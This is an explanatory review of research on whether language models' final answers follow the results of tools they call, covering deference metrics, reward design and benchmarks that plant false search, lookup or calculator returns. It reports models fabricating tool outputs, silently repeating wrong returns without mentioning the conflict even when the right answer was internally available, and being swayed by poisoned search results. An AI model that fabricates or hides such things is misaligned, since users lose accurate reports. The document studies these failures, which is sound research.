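# Whether language models' final answers follow the results of the tools and code they run

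## How a tool's result reaches the final answer

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each token based on all the text before it, including the developer's instructions, the user's question and its own writing so far. Because these models make mistakes in long calculations and their training data stop at a past date, developers connect them to tools such as calculators, code interpreters, databases and search engines. In an example from *Few-shot tool-use doesn't really work (yet)* (Jacovi, 2024), the model writes "Calculate(1 + 2)", which automatically runs the calculator, and the calculator returns 3 for the model to use as input.

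The *tool return* is what a tool sends back. In most systems, the model then writes the answer the user sees, and nothing forces that answer to match the return. The model can repeat the return, misread it, or write something else. How often each happens, and when the model is right to depart from the return, depend a good deal on how the return reaches the answer.

### The loop

According to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers building on its Claude models, the model "never runs anything on its own." It writes a structured request that names a tool and supplies the arguments. The program around the model, called the *harness*, extracts the request, runs the operation, and sends the model the conversation so far with the result added at the end. The harness repeats these steps until the model writes an answer instead of another request. For a few tools, including web search,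 Anthropic's servers do the harness's work, and the developer receives the answer with a record of what ran.

OpenAI's *Function calling* illustrates the same loop with a question about the weather in Paris. The model requests a weather lookup with "Paris" as its argument, the developer's program runs the lookup and sends back a record (temperature 25, unit C), and the model answers that it is 25C in Paris today. The result is normally a plain string, and OpenAI tells developers that the model "will interpret that string as needed."

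A little notation makes the room visible. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, set it out for *tool-integrated reasoning*, in which a model solves a problem by alternating written reasoning with code that an interpreter executes. At step t the model writes some reasoning rₜ and some code cₜ, and the interpreter sends back a return oₜ:

(rₜ, cₜ) ~ M(Q, Tₜ₋₁)

oₜ = E(cₜ)

Tₜ = Tₜ₋₁ ∪ {(rₜ, cₜ, oₜ)}

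Here Q is the question, M the model, E the environment that executes the code, and T the record of the run so far. When the loop ends after n steps, the model writes its answer a in the same way as it wrote everything else:

a ~ M(Q, Tₙ)

The "=" in the line for oₜ means that the code determines what the interpreter returns. The "~" means that text is sampled from the model's probabilities. The answer is sampled this way. The return is part of Tₙ, so it changes the probabilities, often by a great deal, but it does not determine the answer.

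*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly richer version in which the interpreter keeps its variables between calls, so its output depends on earlier code as well as the latest snippet. The interpreter also returns error messages, and a run ends when the model answers or reaches its turn limit. These differences don't change the status of the final line.

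### Three arrangements and a robe

Suppose a user asks a model how many bolts of fibre a robe takes if it needs 2 bolts of blue and half as much white. The model writes one line of Python, `print(2 + 2 // 2)`, and the interpreter prints the correct total, 3. If someone tampers with the interpreter so that the same line prints 4, what the user sees depends on how the developer has connected the interpreter's output to the final answer.

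In a *direct return* design, the harness reports the tool's return as the answer, and the model writes nothing in between. LlamaIndex, a popular toolkit for building such systems, has a setting for this, which its documentation describes in *Controlling Agent Reasoning Loop with Return Direct Tools*. If the model calls a tool with the setting switched on and calls no other tool alongside it, the loop ends and the user gets the return unchanged. LlamaIndex recommends the setting when the developer knows the return is good enough and does not want the model to rewrite it. LangChain, another toolkit, has an equivalent switch, *return_direct*, which is off by default. Program-aided designs, in which the model writes a program and the program's printed value is the answer, are also direct return. With the tampered interpreter, direct return gives 4.

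In the usual arrangement, *answer after return*, the model reads the tool's return and then writes its answer. If the interpreter returns 4 but the model's own arithmetic gives 3, the model may answer with either number. It may also run the code again or remark that something looks wrong with the interpreter. Jacovi distinguishes a variant in which the model drafts an answer first, then calls the tool to check and edit the draft. In this variant, the model still writes its final answer with the return available.

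In *answer before return*, the model writes its answer before the tool's result arrives. OpenAI's *Async tool calling* describes a mode, available from the GPT-6 Astra model onwards, in which the model issues a call and keeps writing while the developer's program runs it. This lets the model start slow lookups early and work on the parts of the request that don't depend on them. Google Cloud's *Asynchronous function calling with Gemini Live API* describes similar behavior in live voice conversation, where calls do not block Gemini models by default and the model keeps talking. A model that answers the robe question in this mode writes 3 from its own reasoning, whatever number the interpreter is about to print. The model can correct itself when the result arrives, and from then on the arrangement is answer after return.

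This mode adds the risk that the model will write "the code gives 3" before the code has returned anything. Even though the number is right, the statement is a *fabrication*, because it presents a value as a tool's when no return supports it. OpenAI's sample instruction for the mode is evidently meant to prevent this: "Use the actual tool result when it arrives; never invent it."

| Arrangement | Interpreter prints 3 | Interpreter prints 4 |
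|---|---|---|
| Direct return | 3 | 4 |
| Answer after return, model follows the return | 3 | 4 |
| Answer after return, model follows its own reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Answer before return | 3 | 3 |

### Deference as a causal property

The middle column of the table is the same for all four systems because, with a working interpreter, each system's answer matches the returned result. That column therefore can't show which systems use the result. The systems differ only in the tampered column.

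*Deference* is the property that the tampering reveals: change the return, hold everything else fixed, and the answer changes with it. Let aᵢ(o′) stand for the answer the model gives to question i when the harness hands it o′ in place of the true return oᵢ, after the same reasoning and the same code. Over N questions, the rate of deference is

D = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[aᵢ(o′ᵢ) = o′ᵢ]

where 1[…] counts one if the statement inside holds and zero if it does not. Direct return has D = 1 by construction, and answer before return has D = 0. For answer after return D can lie anywhere between, and someone has to measure it.

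The substitute o′ in the formula has to differ from both the true return and the *closed-book answer*, the one the model gives with no tool available. Otherwise, a match could come from the model's own knowledge. When the answer is worked out from the return (a total, a verdict, a yes or no), the answer that follows from o′ replaces o′ on the right-hand side. The model also has to regenerate its text after the swap, because a changed step can change the rest of the run. *Project Ariadne* (2026), a framework for auditing AI agents, regenerates every step after the swapped one. It writes the swap of step k as do(sₖ = s′ₖ), a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation.

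In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about pictures using a tool that crops and enlarges part of the image. When they replaced every returned crop with one from a random part of the same picture, some models wrote in their reasoning that the crop did not fit the request, then called the tool repeatedly until they ran out of calls. The crops plainly affected those runs, but the answers did not follow them, and the measure D counts the runs as zero. A looser measure that counted any change in the answer would count many of them as one, so two experiments on the same model can correctly report quite different figures.

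A match between a model's answer and a tool's return doesn't show that the model used the return, because both may be correct independently. A capable model gets 3 for the robe problem unaided, and so does the interpreter, so their agreement is evidence about the problem's difficulty. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, use two scores to separate agreement from dependence. They had models fill in an intermediate structure, such as a marking rubric for a chemistry answer, and then give a decision that the structure strictly implies, such as the total mark. If m is the structure, y is the model's decision and C is the rule that turns a structure into a decision, the first score is the share of cases with C(m) = y. For the second score, the researchers change the structure to m*, ask the model for a new decision y*, and count the case only if C(m) = y and C(m*) =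 y*. The gap between the scores is the share of cases in which the model's decision matched the original structure but not the edited one. Unlike a tool return, the intermediate structure is written by the model itself, but the same logic applies to both.

Comparing a model's accuracy with and without a tool also doesn't show whether its answer depends on the tool's result. Wang and colleagues separate three routes from a question to an answer. The model can answer directly, as if there were no tool, or it can use the content of the result. The call alone can also affect the answer, because asking to enlarge part of an image can make a model more confident in what it was already going to say. They found that even an irrelevant crop moved models towards the correct option. To cancel out the effect of the call, they compare the real result with a substitute returned after an identical call.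 A small difference between the two can still mislead, because a model may be nearly certain of its answer before the call, so a result that agrees with it can't add much confidence. They treat a call as "saturated" when the probability of the correct option already exceeds that of the strongest wrong one by more than 0.95.

### Deference and correctness

When the tampered interpreter returns 4, a model that defers to it is wrong, because the robe still takes 3 bolts. A model that reads the 4 and answers 3 has *overridden* a usable return, in this case correctly. Keeping a correct closed-book answer despite a wrong return is called *retention*.

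Xu and colleagues give an opposite case. The problem asks for a², where a is the smallest distance from the origin to the curve y = ½x² − 9. Since x² = 2y + 18 on the curve, the squared distance is y² + 2y + 18, or (y + 1)² + 17, whose minimum is 17. The model's code returned 17, but its written reasoning had arrived at 18, and it answered 18. Here too the model overrode its code's result, and its answer was marked wrong.

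Whether a high rate of deference (D) is desirable therefore depends on how reliable the tool's results are. The same behaviour would count as gullibility in an experiment that feeds a model false results and as good sense in an audit of sound code.

### What training rewards

Many tool-using models learn through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the text of high-scoring attempts more probable. For mathematics, the score usually depends only on the final answer. Cheng and colleagues write it as r(x, y), a single reward given at the end of the run y on problem x. The simplest method assigns this reward to every token the model wrote. GRPO, a common refinement, samples several attempts at the same problem and assigns each one its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

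In the robe problem, one attempt might read the 3 from the interpreter's return, while another might work out 3 first, call the interpreter anyway, and write 3 whatever came back. Both are correct, so they receive identical credit. If every attempt in the group is correct, GRPO gives them all zero credit and the model learns nothing from the problem. Either way, training does not strengthen the link between return and answer. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that this is why the image models they studied so often call a tool without using what it returns. They say a proper test would need matched training runs that differ only in the reward.

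The link is not wholly without reward, though. Suppose a model's own reasoning gives m and the tool returns o. Where m and o agree, following one or the other earns the same. Where they differ, the average advantage of always following the return over always following one's own reasoning is

P(o right, m wrong) − P(o wrong, m right)

Outcome-only reward therefore teaches a model to defer to its tools only through problems that the model gets wrong unaided and the tool gets right. Hardly any easy problems are like this. Cheng and colleagues train on olympiad-level problems chosen to be too hard for text-only reasoning. They give no bonus for calling the interpreter, arguing that such a bonus is hard to tune and encourages the model to game it.

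*TACO* (2026) changes the reward instead. It has the model answer just before the tool call and again afterwards, scores both answers, and rewards the call by the difference. The reward is positive when the call turns a wrong answer right, negative when it turns a right answer wrong, and zero when the score doesn't change, as in the robe example. This comes closer to rewarding the model for using the tool's result, but the second answer also benefits from any further reasoning the result prompted, so the difference measures the combined effect of the call and that reasoning.

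Benchmarks that score only final answers have the same limitation. As *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) points out, if the interpreter crashes on the robe problem, a model that reports the crash and a model that claims the code printed 5 get the same score, because neither answers 3. *ToolFailBench* (2026) adds that success on a long task combines planning, choice of tool, execution and use of the tool's result. Its own test isolates the last of these by checking whether the model's answer uses the result the tool returned.

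### Always follow, or judge

One position is that answers should always follow the tool. Interpreters do not make arithmetic mistakes, and people can check and correct a system whose answers track its inputs. Somov and colleagues give the examples of a doctor who corrects an item on a diagnostic checklist and a teacher who adjusts a rubric score, each expecting the final decision to change accordingly. Direct return builds this position into the harness. Developers can also instruct the model to follow the tool, as in OpenAI's sample instruction "Respond only with a horoscope generated by a tool."

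Xu and colleagues, by contrast, want models to learn when to trust the tool and when to trust their own reasoning. They count ignored returns as a serious fault, but they also warn against accepting returns blindly. An example from Cheng and colleagues' paper shows how accepting a return blindly can go wrong. A model worked through a counting problem in prose and reached 2420/32, which is 75.625 and so cannot be a count. It then wrote code that hard-coded the same faulty assumptions and used whole-number division, which dropped the fraction. The interpreter ran the code correctly and printed 75, and the model gave that as its answer. The correct answer was 88. Always following the tool does not prevent this kind of error, because the result repeated the model's own mistake and hid the fraction that could have revealed it.

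A model that judges its tools' results for itself is more accurate than one that always follows them only if it corrects wrong results more often than it replaces right ones with wrong answers, and both can be measured. That balance presumably varies with the tool, since a calculator given correct inputs rarely returns a wrong result and a search engine does so much more often. It also varies with who wrote the query or the code, which in most of these systems is the model itself.

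## Experiments that plant a lookup result against the model's memory

A *planted conflict* is an experiment that tests whether a model's final answer comes from a tool's result or from the model itself. Researchers choose a result that contradicts the answer the model would probably give without the tool, present it as the tool's real output, and check which value appears in the final answer. When the tool is a search engine or database, the model's own answer comes from its memory, meaning the facts it learned in training.

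### Conflicting passages, before tools

Researchers planted false passages before they planted false tool results. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked eight models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, factual questions and then showed each model text supporting a different answer. The models tended to keep their own answers when the text had only one name swapped for another, as in a sentence that made London the capital of the USA and the home of the Washington Monument, but they tended to switch when ChatGPT wrote a fluent passage supporting the new answer. Given only two such passages, GPT-4 kept its own answer on 8.9% of the questions where it chose either that answer or the new one, and ChatGPT did so on 3.7%.

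GPT-4 yielded to unanimous evidence against its answer, but it often kept its answer when the evidence was mixed. Given one passage supporting each answer, it kept its own 65.4% of the time. Given two passages against its answer and one for it, it still kept its answer on 50.3% of the questions. This difference matters for interpreting later experiments with search engines.

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) varied the size of the error instead. They assembled 1,294 questions in six domains, from drug doses to Olympic records, each with a document containing the answer, and then changed that answer by varying amounts. One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which is 30 mg. Without a document, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. It answered 45 when the document gave 45, but still answered 20 when the document gave 3, 12 or 300. Across six models, when the model's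 own answer was right and the document was wrong, the model gave the document's answer in 31.3% (Claude Opus) to 62.6% (GPT-3.5) of cases. Models followed a document less often when its error was larger or when they had assigned a higher probability to the words of their own answer.

Wu and colleagues also tested the opposite case, where the document was correct and the model's memory was wrong. The models then followed the document 79.3% to 90.3% of the time. Without such cases, a model that ignored documents altogether would get a perfect score.

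Having both cases makes it possible to say when following is the better bet. Suppose the model's own answer to a question is right with probability p, the return is right with probability q, and the errors are independent. The advantage of following, given earlier for training rewards, is then q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p, or q − p, so the return is the better bet exactly when

q > p

A model should follow a tool's result whenever the tool is more reliable than the model's own answer to the question. If a search engine is right 95% of the time, the model should follow it on any question that the model alone would get right less than 95% of the time. A model can therefore adopt a planted falsehood without having reasoned badly. Ideally, a model would follow results less often as its confidence in its own answer rises and as the results become less plausible. Wu and colleagues found both patterns to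 some degree.

Both studies put the text directly in the prompt. With a real tool, the model must first write a valid call, the result is marked as tool output, and the model may be able to run another lookup. Any of these differences can change how often the answer follows the result.

### Returns that the instructions declare true

Harsh Soni's *ToolFailBench*, released in July 2026, contains 1,000 single-question tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the model needs a tool, and a mock tool returns a prepared value chosen to conflict with what the model likely remembers. For instance, a stock-price tool returns $247.83 when the model would likely remember about $180 from its training data. The other 250 tasks are controls, in which the model has the same tools but should answer directly, such as by explaining how dollar-cost averaging works.

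In each task, the model first receives the question and the tools and chooses whether to make a call. If it writes a valid call, it receives the mock return and must give a final answer, with further calls switched off. This lets Soni distinguish a model that never did a lookup from one that did and then disregarded the result.

Each response to the 750 tool tasks gets one label. *Tool-Skip* means the model made no valid, executed call. *Result-Ignore* means it made the call but its answer does not reflect the result. *Output-Fabrication* means its answer adds figures, identifiers or other structured details that the result does not contain. Any other response counts as clean use. On a control task, any call counts as *Unnecessary-Tool-Use*.

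A rule-based program and two language models assign the labels by majority vote, and the program's label stands when all three disagree. The program looks for the expected value in the answer, so it misses faithful paraphrases. The two models jointly overruled it in 8.4% of judgments. Agreement on the Result-Ignore label was only moderate (a Fleiss' κ of 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Small differences between models therefore mean little.

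Nineteen models completed the test. Grok 4.3 had the highest rate of clean use, 86.33%. The Result-Ignore rate ranged from 0.67% for two Qwen models to 30.43% for Llama-3.1-8B, but no model other than the two Llama 3.1 models exceeded 5.48%. Models fell short of a perfect score mostly because they didn't call the tool. Grok 4.3, for example, skipped the tool on 11.80% of tasks and ignored its result on 1.74%.

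These rates all have the 750 tasks as their denominator, including tasks on which the model made no call and so had no return to ignore. To learn how often a model disregards a return it has actually received, one has to divide by the tasks with an executed call:

ignored per call = Result-Ignore rate ÷ (100% − Tool-Skip rate)

For Llama-3.1-8B that is 30.43 ÷ 79.36, or about 38%.

| Model | Tool skipped (% of tasks) | Return ignored (% of tasks) | Return ignored (% of executed calls) | Clean use (% of executed calls) |
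|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 19.87 | 0.67 | 0.8 | 99.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.80 | 1.74 | 2.0 | 97.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.64 | 4.41 | 5.2 | 94.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 14.17 | 5.48 | 6.4 | 92.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.23 | 11.17 | 14.7 | 82.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.64 | 30.43 | 38.3 | 59.6 |

The conversion changes the order at the top of the table. Qwen3.6-27B ranks fourth on Soni's leaderboard, behind Grok 4.3, because it skips more calls, but it almost always uses a result once it has one. Llama-3.1-8B called a tool on 98.39% of the control tasks, where it needed none, yet it made the least use of the results its tools returned.

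Even the per-call figure overstates how often models override their tools, because the judges' instructions also apply Result-Ignore to empty or generic answers, which don't substitute another value for the tool's result. Soni also did not ask each model for its closed-book answer, so the remembered value is the designer's guess at what the model would answer from memory.

The system prompt matters more. Soni prints the finance prompt, which tells the model that the tool return is "ground truth" and that it must report the returned value even if that contradicts its memory. In the terms used above, the prompt sets q to 1, so following the tool is right by stipulation. The low rates for most models show that they comply with such an instruction, but not what they would do if the prompt left the matter open. The benchmark also contains no return that it scores as wrong, so a direct-return system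 would pass every task on which the call went through.

Even with that instruction, models ignored tool results most often in finance. Across the 17 models other than the Llamas, the median Result-Ignore rate was 12.24% in finance and 0.68% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that remembered share prices and price-to-earnings ratios compete with the returned ones. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, though. Both medians use only the rule-based program, which can mark a faithful answer as a failure if it does not copy the expected text, and the three raters agreed least in finance.

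### Scoring both directions

In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) let the model choose between its memory and the tool, and some of the tool results are wrong. They extracted 542 standalone factual questions from ToolHop, an existing collection of multi-step tool questions. About half are on history, film and genealogy. Each question has a verified answer, a tool call that runs, and at least one plausible wrong answer of the same type.

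Each model first answers a question from memory, under a prompt that demands a best guess. It then sees the same question with a lookup result that the researchers know to be right or wrong. One question asks who played Colonel Potter in the television series *M\*A\*S\*H*. From memory, the model correctly answered Harry Morgan. When the lookup result named McLean Stevenson, who played a different commanding officer, it answered McLean Stevenson.

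Since the researchers know whether each source is right, every trial has a correct response:

| | Return is correct | Return is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book answer is correct | Give the answer both sources support | Keep the closed-book answer |
| Closed-book answer is wrong | Follow the return | Reject both, point out the disagreement and decline to answer |

*Retention* is the success rate in the top right cell, and *correct-tool following* is the success rate in the bottom left. *Incorrect-tool following* is the rate at which the model repeats the wrong return in the bottom right. A model with a fixed preference for memory or for tools can't do well in all four cells. For example, a model that copied every return would score 0% on retention and 100% on both tool-following measures.

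| Model | Retention (%) | Correct return followed (%) | Wrong return repeated when both sources are wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.1 | 93.1 | 78.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 10.9 | 86.0 | 78.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.2 | 86.3 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.5 | 91.8 | 86.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 21 | 96 | 85 |

The four small models come fairly close to copying what the tool returns. Llama-3.1-8B's results under the benchmark's reference wording show how much its few departures help or hurt. Without the tool, the model answered 162 questions correctly and 378 incorrectly. Given wrong returns on the 162, it kept its right answer on 15 (9.3%). Given correct returns on the 378, it failed to follow them on 46 (12.2%). If right and wrong returns were equally common, its departures would lose about three correct answers for each one they saved. Leaving aside questions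 where memory and tool agree, always copying would give more correct answers unless the tool was wrong more than three-quarters of the time.

However, a low retention rate is not a fault in itself. In a pilot that allowed the reply "unknown", Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer 104 of 107 questions. Many of the closed-book answers that the benchmark counts as correct must therefore be guesses, and it is sensible for a model to give up a guess when a database contradicts it. Because the benchmark forces models to guess, Varlamov and colleagues treat their retention figures as upper bounds on retention in ordinary use.

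The one larger model tested was a compressed version of Llama-3.3-70B. On 185 questions that both it and Llama-3.1-8B could answer unaided, it kept its correct answer 13.3 points more often than the smaller model. It still abandoned a correct answer about four times in five, and it was more likely than the smaller model to repeat a wrong lookup result when it had no right answer of its own. The larger model is also newer, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size.

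In the main test, the researchers paste a tool result into a prompt which states that the model called the tool and cannot call it again. The models make real calls only in a side experiment, which uses questions they can already answer and tools that return correct results. There, Llama-3.1-8B's final answer matched the result in 99.2% of runs when the harness imposed a particular call and forced its arguments into a valid format, and in 32.8% when the model could call freely. The researchers used the logs to trace the drop to malformed arguments, such as a true-or-false value written as a text string, and imposing the format again restored the higher rate. A low match between answers and tool results in a working system can thus come from failed calls rather than from a model that disregards its tools.

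### How far the rate depends on the test

Varlamov and colleagues asked every question with three wordings of the surrounding instructions. Retention within a model moved by 7 to 15 points between wordings, about as much as the models differ from one another. Qwen2.5-7B had the highest retention of the four small instruction-tuned models under one wording and the lowest under another. In a separate run with Llama-3.1-8B, they deleted the sentence that rules out another tool call, which is unrelated to the tool's reliability. Retention barely moved, but the model followed correct tool results 9.3 points less often.

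They also presented the same value as a snippet from a document search. Llama-3.1-8B then repeated wrong values 11 points less often and Qwen2.5-7B 35 points less often, while the other three models in the experiment showed no clear change. Llama also followed correct values 12 points less often, so it seems to follow snippets less whether or not they are correct. Qwen followed correct values 25 points less often, a smaller drop than for wrong values, so it was partly distinguishing between the two. If this holds more widely, experiments with passages, such as ClashEval, understate how readily models follow tools.

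Making the planted value less plausible did not significantly help any of the four instruction-tuned models keep a correct answer. When the answer was a person, an implausible substitute was someone from another country or from a time 150 to 600 years away. When neither the model's memory nor the lookup result was right, every model repeated the distant value less often than a close one, by 8.2 to 19.7 points, so the models evidently detected the implausibility.

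In one revision of the benchmark, annotators replaced 271 of the 276 wrong values with ones that a stale or faulty tool could realistically return. All five models then repeated wrong values more often, by 15 to 22 percentage points. Between an earlier version and the released one, the 70B model's retention rate fell from 83.7% to 21.3%. Several things changed between those versions, so no single revision explains the drop, but a retention rate clearly depends on the test as much as on the model.

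### What the answer leaves out

Two annotators read 120 responses in which the lookup result had been wrong, looking for any acknowledgement that the result disagreed with what the model knew. They found none, which puts the true rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. A complaint that the result did not fit the question counted only if the model referred to its own knowledge. On an earlier version of the benchmark, 11 of 118 responses had acknowledged the conflict, but both the questions and the criterion have changed since. Users who see only the final answer cannot tell that the model would otherwise have answered differently. Varlamov and colleagues asked annotators how an assistant should behave in 100 such conflicts, and the annotators generally wanted it to point out the disagreement.

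The silence could mean that the wrong tool result had removed the right answer from the model's computation. Varlamov and colleagues read the model's internal state just before it began to answer, using a method that converts the state into a ranking of vocabulary entries. In Llama-3.1-8B, the model's own closed-book answer had a median rank of 1, the top position, even in runs where the model wrote the tool's wrong value. In Gemma-2-9B its median rank was 2. For comparison, the closed-book answers to other questions had median ranks of 421 and 538. In Qwen2.5-7B, the right answer had a median rank of about 26,000.

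In two of the three families, then, the model seems to have had its right answer available while it wrote the wrong one. The measurement is generous because it takes the answer's best rank over a band of the model's layers. In some runs the answer appeared in the prompt, which makes a high rank less surprising, but the pattern held in the runs where it did not. Varlamov and colleagues don't base any of their main conclusions on this probe. A high rank shows that an answer is available but doesn't measure the model's confidence in it, which we would need to know to call the deference a mistake.

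### Conflict rates without a planted return

In *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025) had earlier tried to measure how often tools and memory disagree when no result is planted. They gave seven models questions from five standard tests, mostly of mathematics, science and general knowledge, and asked each question twice, once with a prompt to use only internal memory and once with a prompt to use only external tools. They counted a conflict whenever the two answers differed. The conflict rate ranged from 14.1% for GPT-4o to 83.2% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that the company Groq had adapted for tool use. They give the average as 49.8%, but the seven rates in their table average 39.9%.

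The tool answer and the memory answer differ whenever the tool corrects a mistake, as it is meant to, so a conflict between them is not a failure to follow the tool. The researchers also cannot control which source is right and can only sort the cases afterwards. For GPT-4o, only the tool answer was right on 7.2% of questions, only the memory answer on 2.7%, and neither on 4.2%.

It is also doubtful that tools ran every time. The evidence for tool use is the instruction in the prompt and the model's description of which tools it used. The researchers dropped responses that did not comply, but their description of the method mentions no log of executed calls. A model can describe a call that never happened, so its description is weak evidence that a tool ran.

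The published figures are somewhat suspicious. Each source's accuracy is the share of questions that both memory and tools got right plus the share that only that source got right. Groq's model was right on 48.8% of questions from memory and 11.9% with tools. QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, was right on 54.5% and 26.7%. A working calculator or interpreter should not make a model that much worse at these tests. Malformed calls or tool results that the model made up seem more likely explanations.

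Finally, the researchers showed each model both of its answers and asked it to settle the conflict. They report a *tool bias*, meant to measure how often a model sides with the tool when its memory is right, and a *memory bias* for the reverse. As printed, the formula for tool bias always equals 1, because it gives the probability that the tool answer is wrong given that the tool answer is wrong and the memory answer is right. The formula for memory bias has the same error. If the paper intended the definitions it cites from Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o sided with the tool in 41.7% of cases where only its memory was right, and with its memory in 41.9% of cases where only the tool was right, so it did not clearly favour either.

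The three weakest models had tool biases between 0.0% and 0.2%, which Cheng, Pan and Amiri interpret as almost total reliance on memory. The small models in MemToC did nearly the opposite. One difference is that Varlamov and colleagues supplied a structured return from outside the model, whereas the "tool" answer here was written by the model itself. Given the doubts about execution and the broken formulas here, the MemToC figures are better evidence of how small models use a return.

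### Live search and newer models

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, let 14 models run real web searches with their own queries, as many times as they needed, and altered the results. The 418 questions come from FreshQA, which labels each question by how quickly its answer changes. The researchers chose a wrong answer to each question in advance, and a language model rewrote the search results so that the wrong answer fitted the surrounding text. Some wrong answers were plausible, such as Olaf Scholz for the current German chancellor. Others were taken from an unrelated question, such as "11" for the chancellor, or were invented, such as "Teslan Fengrave".

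On average, the models adopted the plausible answers 68.0% of the time, the made-up names 36.9% and the unrelated answers 12.6%, so plausibility mattered a good deal here.

The more telling figure covers questions that a model had answered correctly in at least two of three attempts without tools. On these, the plausible wrong answer still displaced the right one 56.4% of the time on average, ranging from 21.3% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 76.4% for GPT-5.4 nano. Yang and colleagues call this the "override rate", meaning that the tool's result overrides the model's own answer. The small models in MemToC gave up right answers more often, 83% to 93% of the time, but MemToC counted a model as knowing an answer after a single correct forced guess. Reasoning before answering lowered the displacement rate from 66.4% to 44.1% for the larger of two Qwen3 models and from 75.2% to 38.5% for the smaller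 one.

Some of this deference is reasonable, since models adopted wrong answers most often on fast-changing questions, where their memory is likely to be out of date. But displacement stayed above one half even for facts that never change. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the altered results.

The set-up is harsh in that the researchers fixed one wrong answer per question, so a model that searched again to check would get the same one. GPT-4 yielded to this kind of unanimous evidence in the experiments of Xie and colleagues. A real search engine presumably returns mixed results more often, so the experiment is closer to searching a source that is uniformly out of date or deliberately poisoned.

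Yang and colleagues also compared ways of presenting the same false content. In the search task, the models adopted it at similar rates whether it came from a tool call or from the user, and more often when it appeared under a heading for retrieved context. In MemToC, by contrast, a snippet influenced models less than a tool return did. The two results come from different models and wordings, but together they suggest that no presentation is reliably the most persuasive.

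Yang and colleagues read the models' reasoning where it was available and found cases in which a model questioned a tool's result, and even wrote down the correct value, but then gave the user the false one without a warning. This fits the MemToC annotations, except that here the doubt is visible in the written reasoning.

Yang and colleagues repeated the search test on part of FreshQA with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 to see whether stronger models resist planted answers. All four adopted plausible wrong answers about half the time. On questions they had answered correctly without tools, they switched to the wrong answer in 33.3% to 40.0% of cases, well below the 56.4% average for the main group. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a smaller model, had an even lower rate of 21.3% on the full set. The study included no GPT-6 models.

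In longer tasks, misleading tool results can do more harm than introducing a wrong fact. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) gave agents persistently misleading feedback as they worked through a task in a loop. Agents that had benefited from accurate tools could end up doing worse than in a matched condition where the loop gave them no evidence and they had to rely on what they knew.

Other evidence on recent models comes from tests that use documents instead of executed tools. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini with a document that contradicted the model's answer. When a single prompt only told the model that it had previously given that answer, GPT-5.5 followed the document 98.2% of the time, Claude 94.2% and Gemini 97.1%. When the exchange took place over several turns, GPT-5.5 fell to 84.0% and Claude to 85.1%, while Gemini fell only to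 96.0%.

In the several-turn version, GPT-5.5 and Claude followed the document less often when they were more certain of their own answers, as the comparison of q and p implies they should. GPT-5.5 followed it on 94.6% of low-certainty questions and 71.0% of high-certainty ones, and Claude on 95.3% and 71.7%. Gemini followed it at nearly the same rate on both, 96.0% and 94.5%.

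## Experiments with wrong calculators and fallible predictors

When a calculator returns a wrong product, the model can multiply the numbers itself, but when a search result contains a wrong name, the model can only compare it with its memory or search again. Tools such as trained classifiers fall between these cases, because the model can't recompute their outputs but could weigh them against other evidence.

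### The broken calculator

In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five models a calculator that returned wrong answers with no error message. A program generated 300 equations, each combining three whole numbers with two operations from addition, subtraction and multiplication, such as 9 × (20 + 7). The numbers lay between −20 and 20 in the easy equations, −100 and 100 in the medium ones, and −1,000 and 1,000 in the hard ones. The prompt showed the equation and the calculator's supposed result, so the models made no calls themselves. The researchers had altered this result in one of three ways. For (2 + 3) × 5, *digit replacement* might turn 25 into 21, *magnitude shift* into 205, and *sign inversion* into −25.

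The table gives the percentage of equations each model answered correctly. For the last column, the prompt also included a request to reason step by step and a warning that the tool "can sometimes give incorrect answers".

| Model | No tool, best prompt | Correct calculator | Broken calculator | Broken calculator, reasoning and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85.3 | 98.7 | 22.7 | 81 |
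| GPT-4 | 89.7 | 97.7 | 76.0 | 89 |
| Command-R | 63.3 | 86.3 | 16.0 | 42 |
| Command-R+ | 77.3 | 93.7 | 56.7 | 84 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 90.3 | 98.3 | 83.7 | 95 |

Every model did worse with the broken calculator than with none, and GPT-3.5 lost 62.6 points. Sun and colleagues report that the models tended to copy the wrong value and invent a justification for it. The size of the drop depended partly on the prompt. GPT-3.5 reached 85.3% without a tool only when the prompt included worked examples, and with those examples it scored 87% using the broken calculator.

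The warning alone raised GPT-3.5 from 23% to 53%. Sun and colleagues tried adding a confidence score for the returned value and a checklist (sign, magnitude, last digit, all digits), but neither was consistently better than the plain warning. With the warning and step-by-step reasoning, Command-R+ and Gemini 1.5 did better with a broken calculator than with none. This may be because a value with one wrong digit or a flipped sign still contains most of the right answer.

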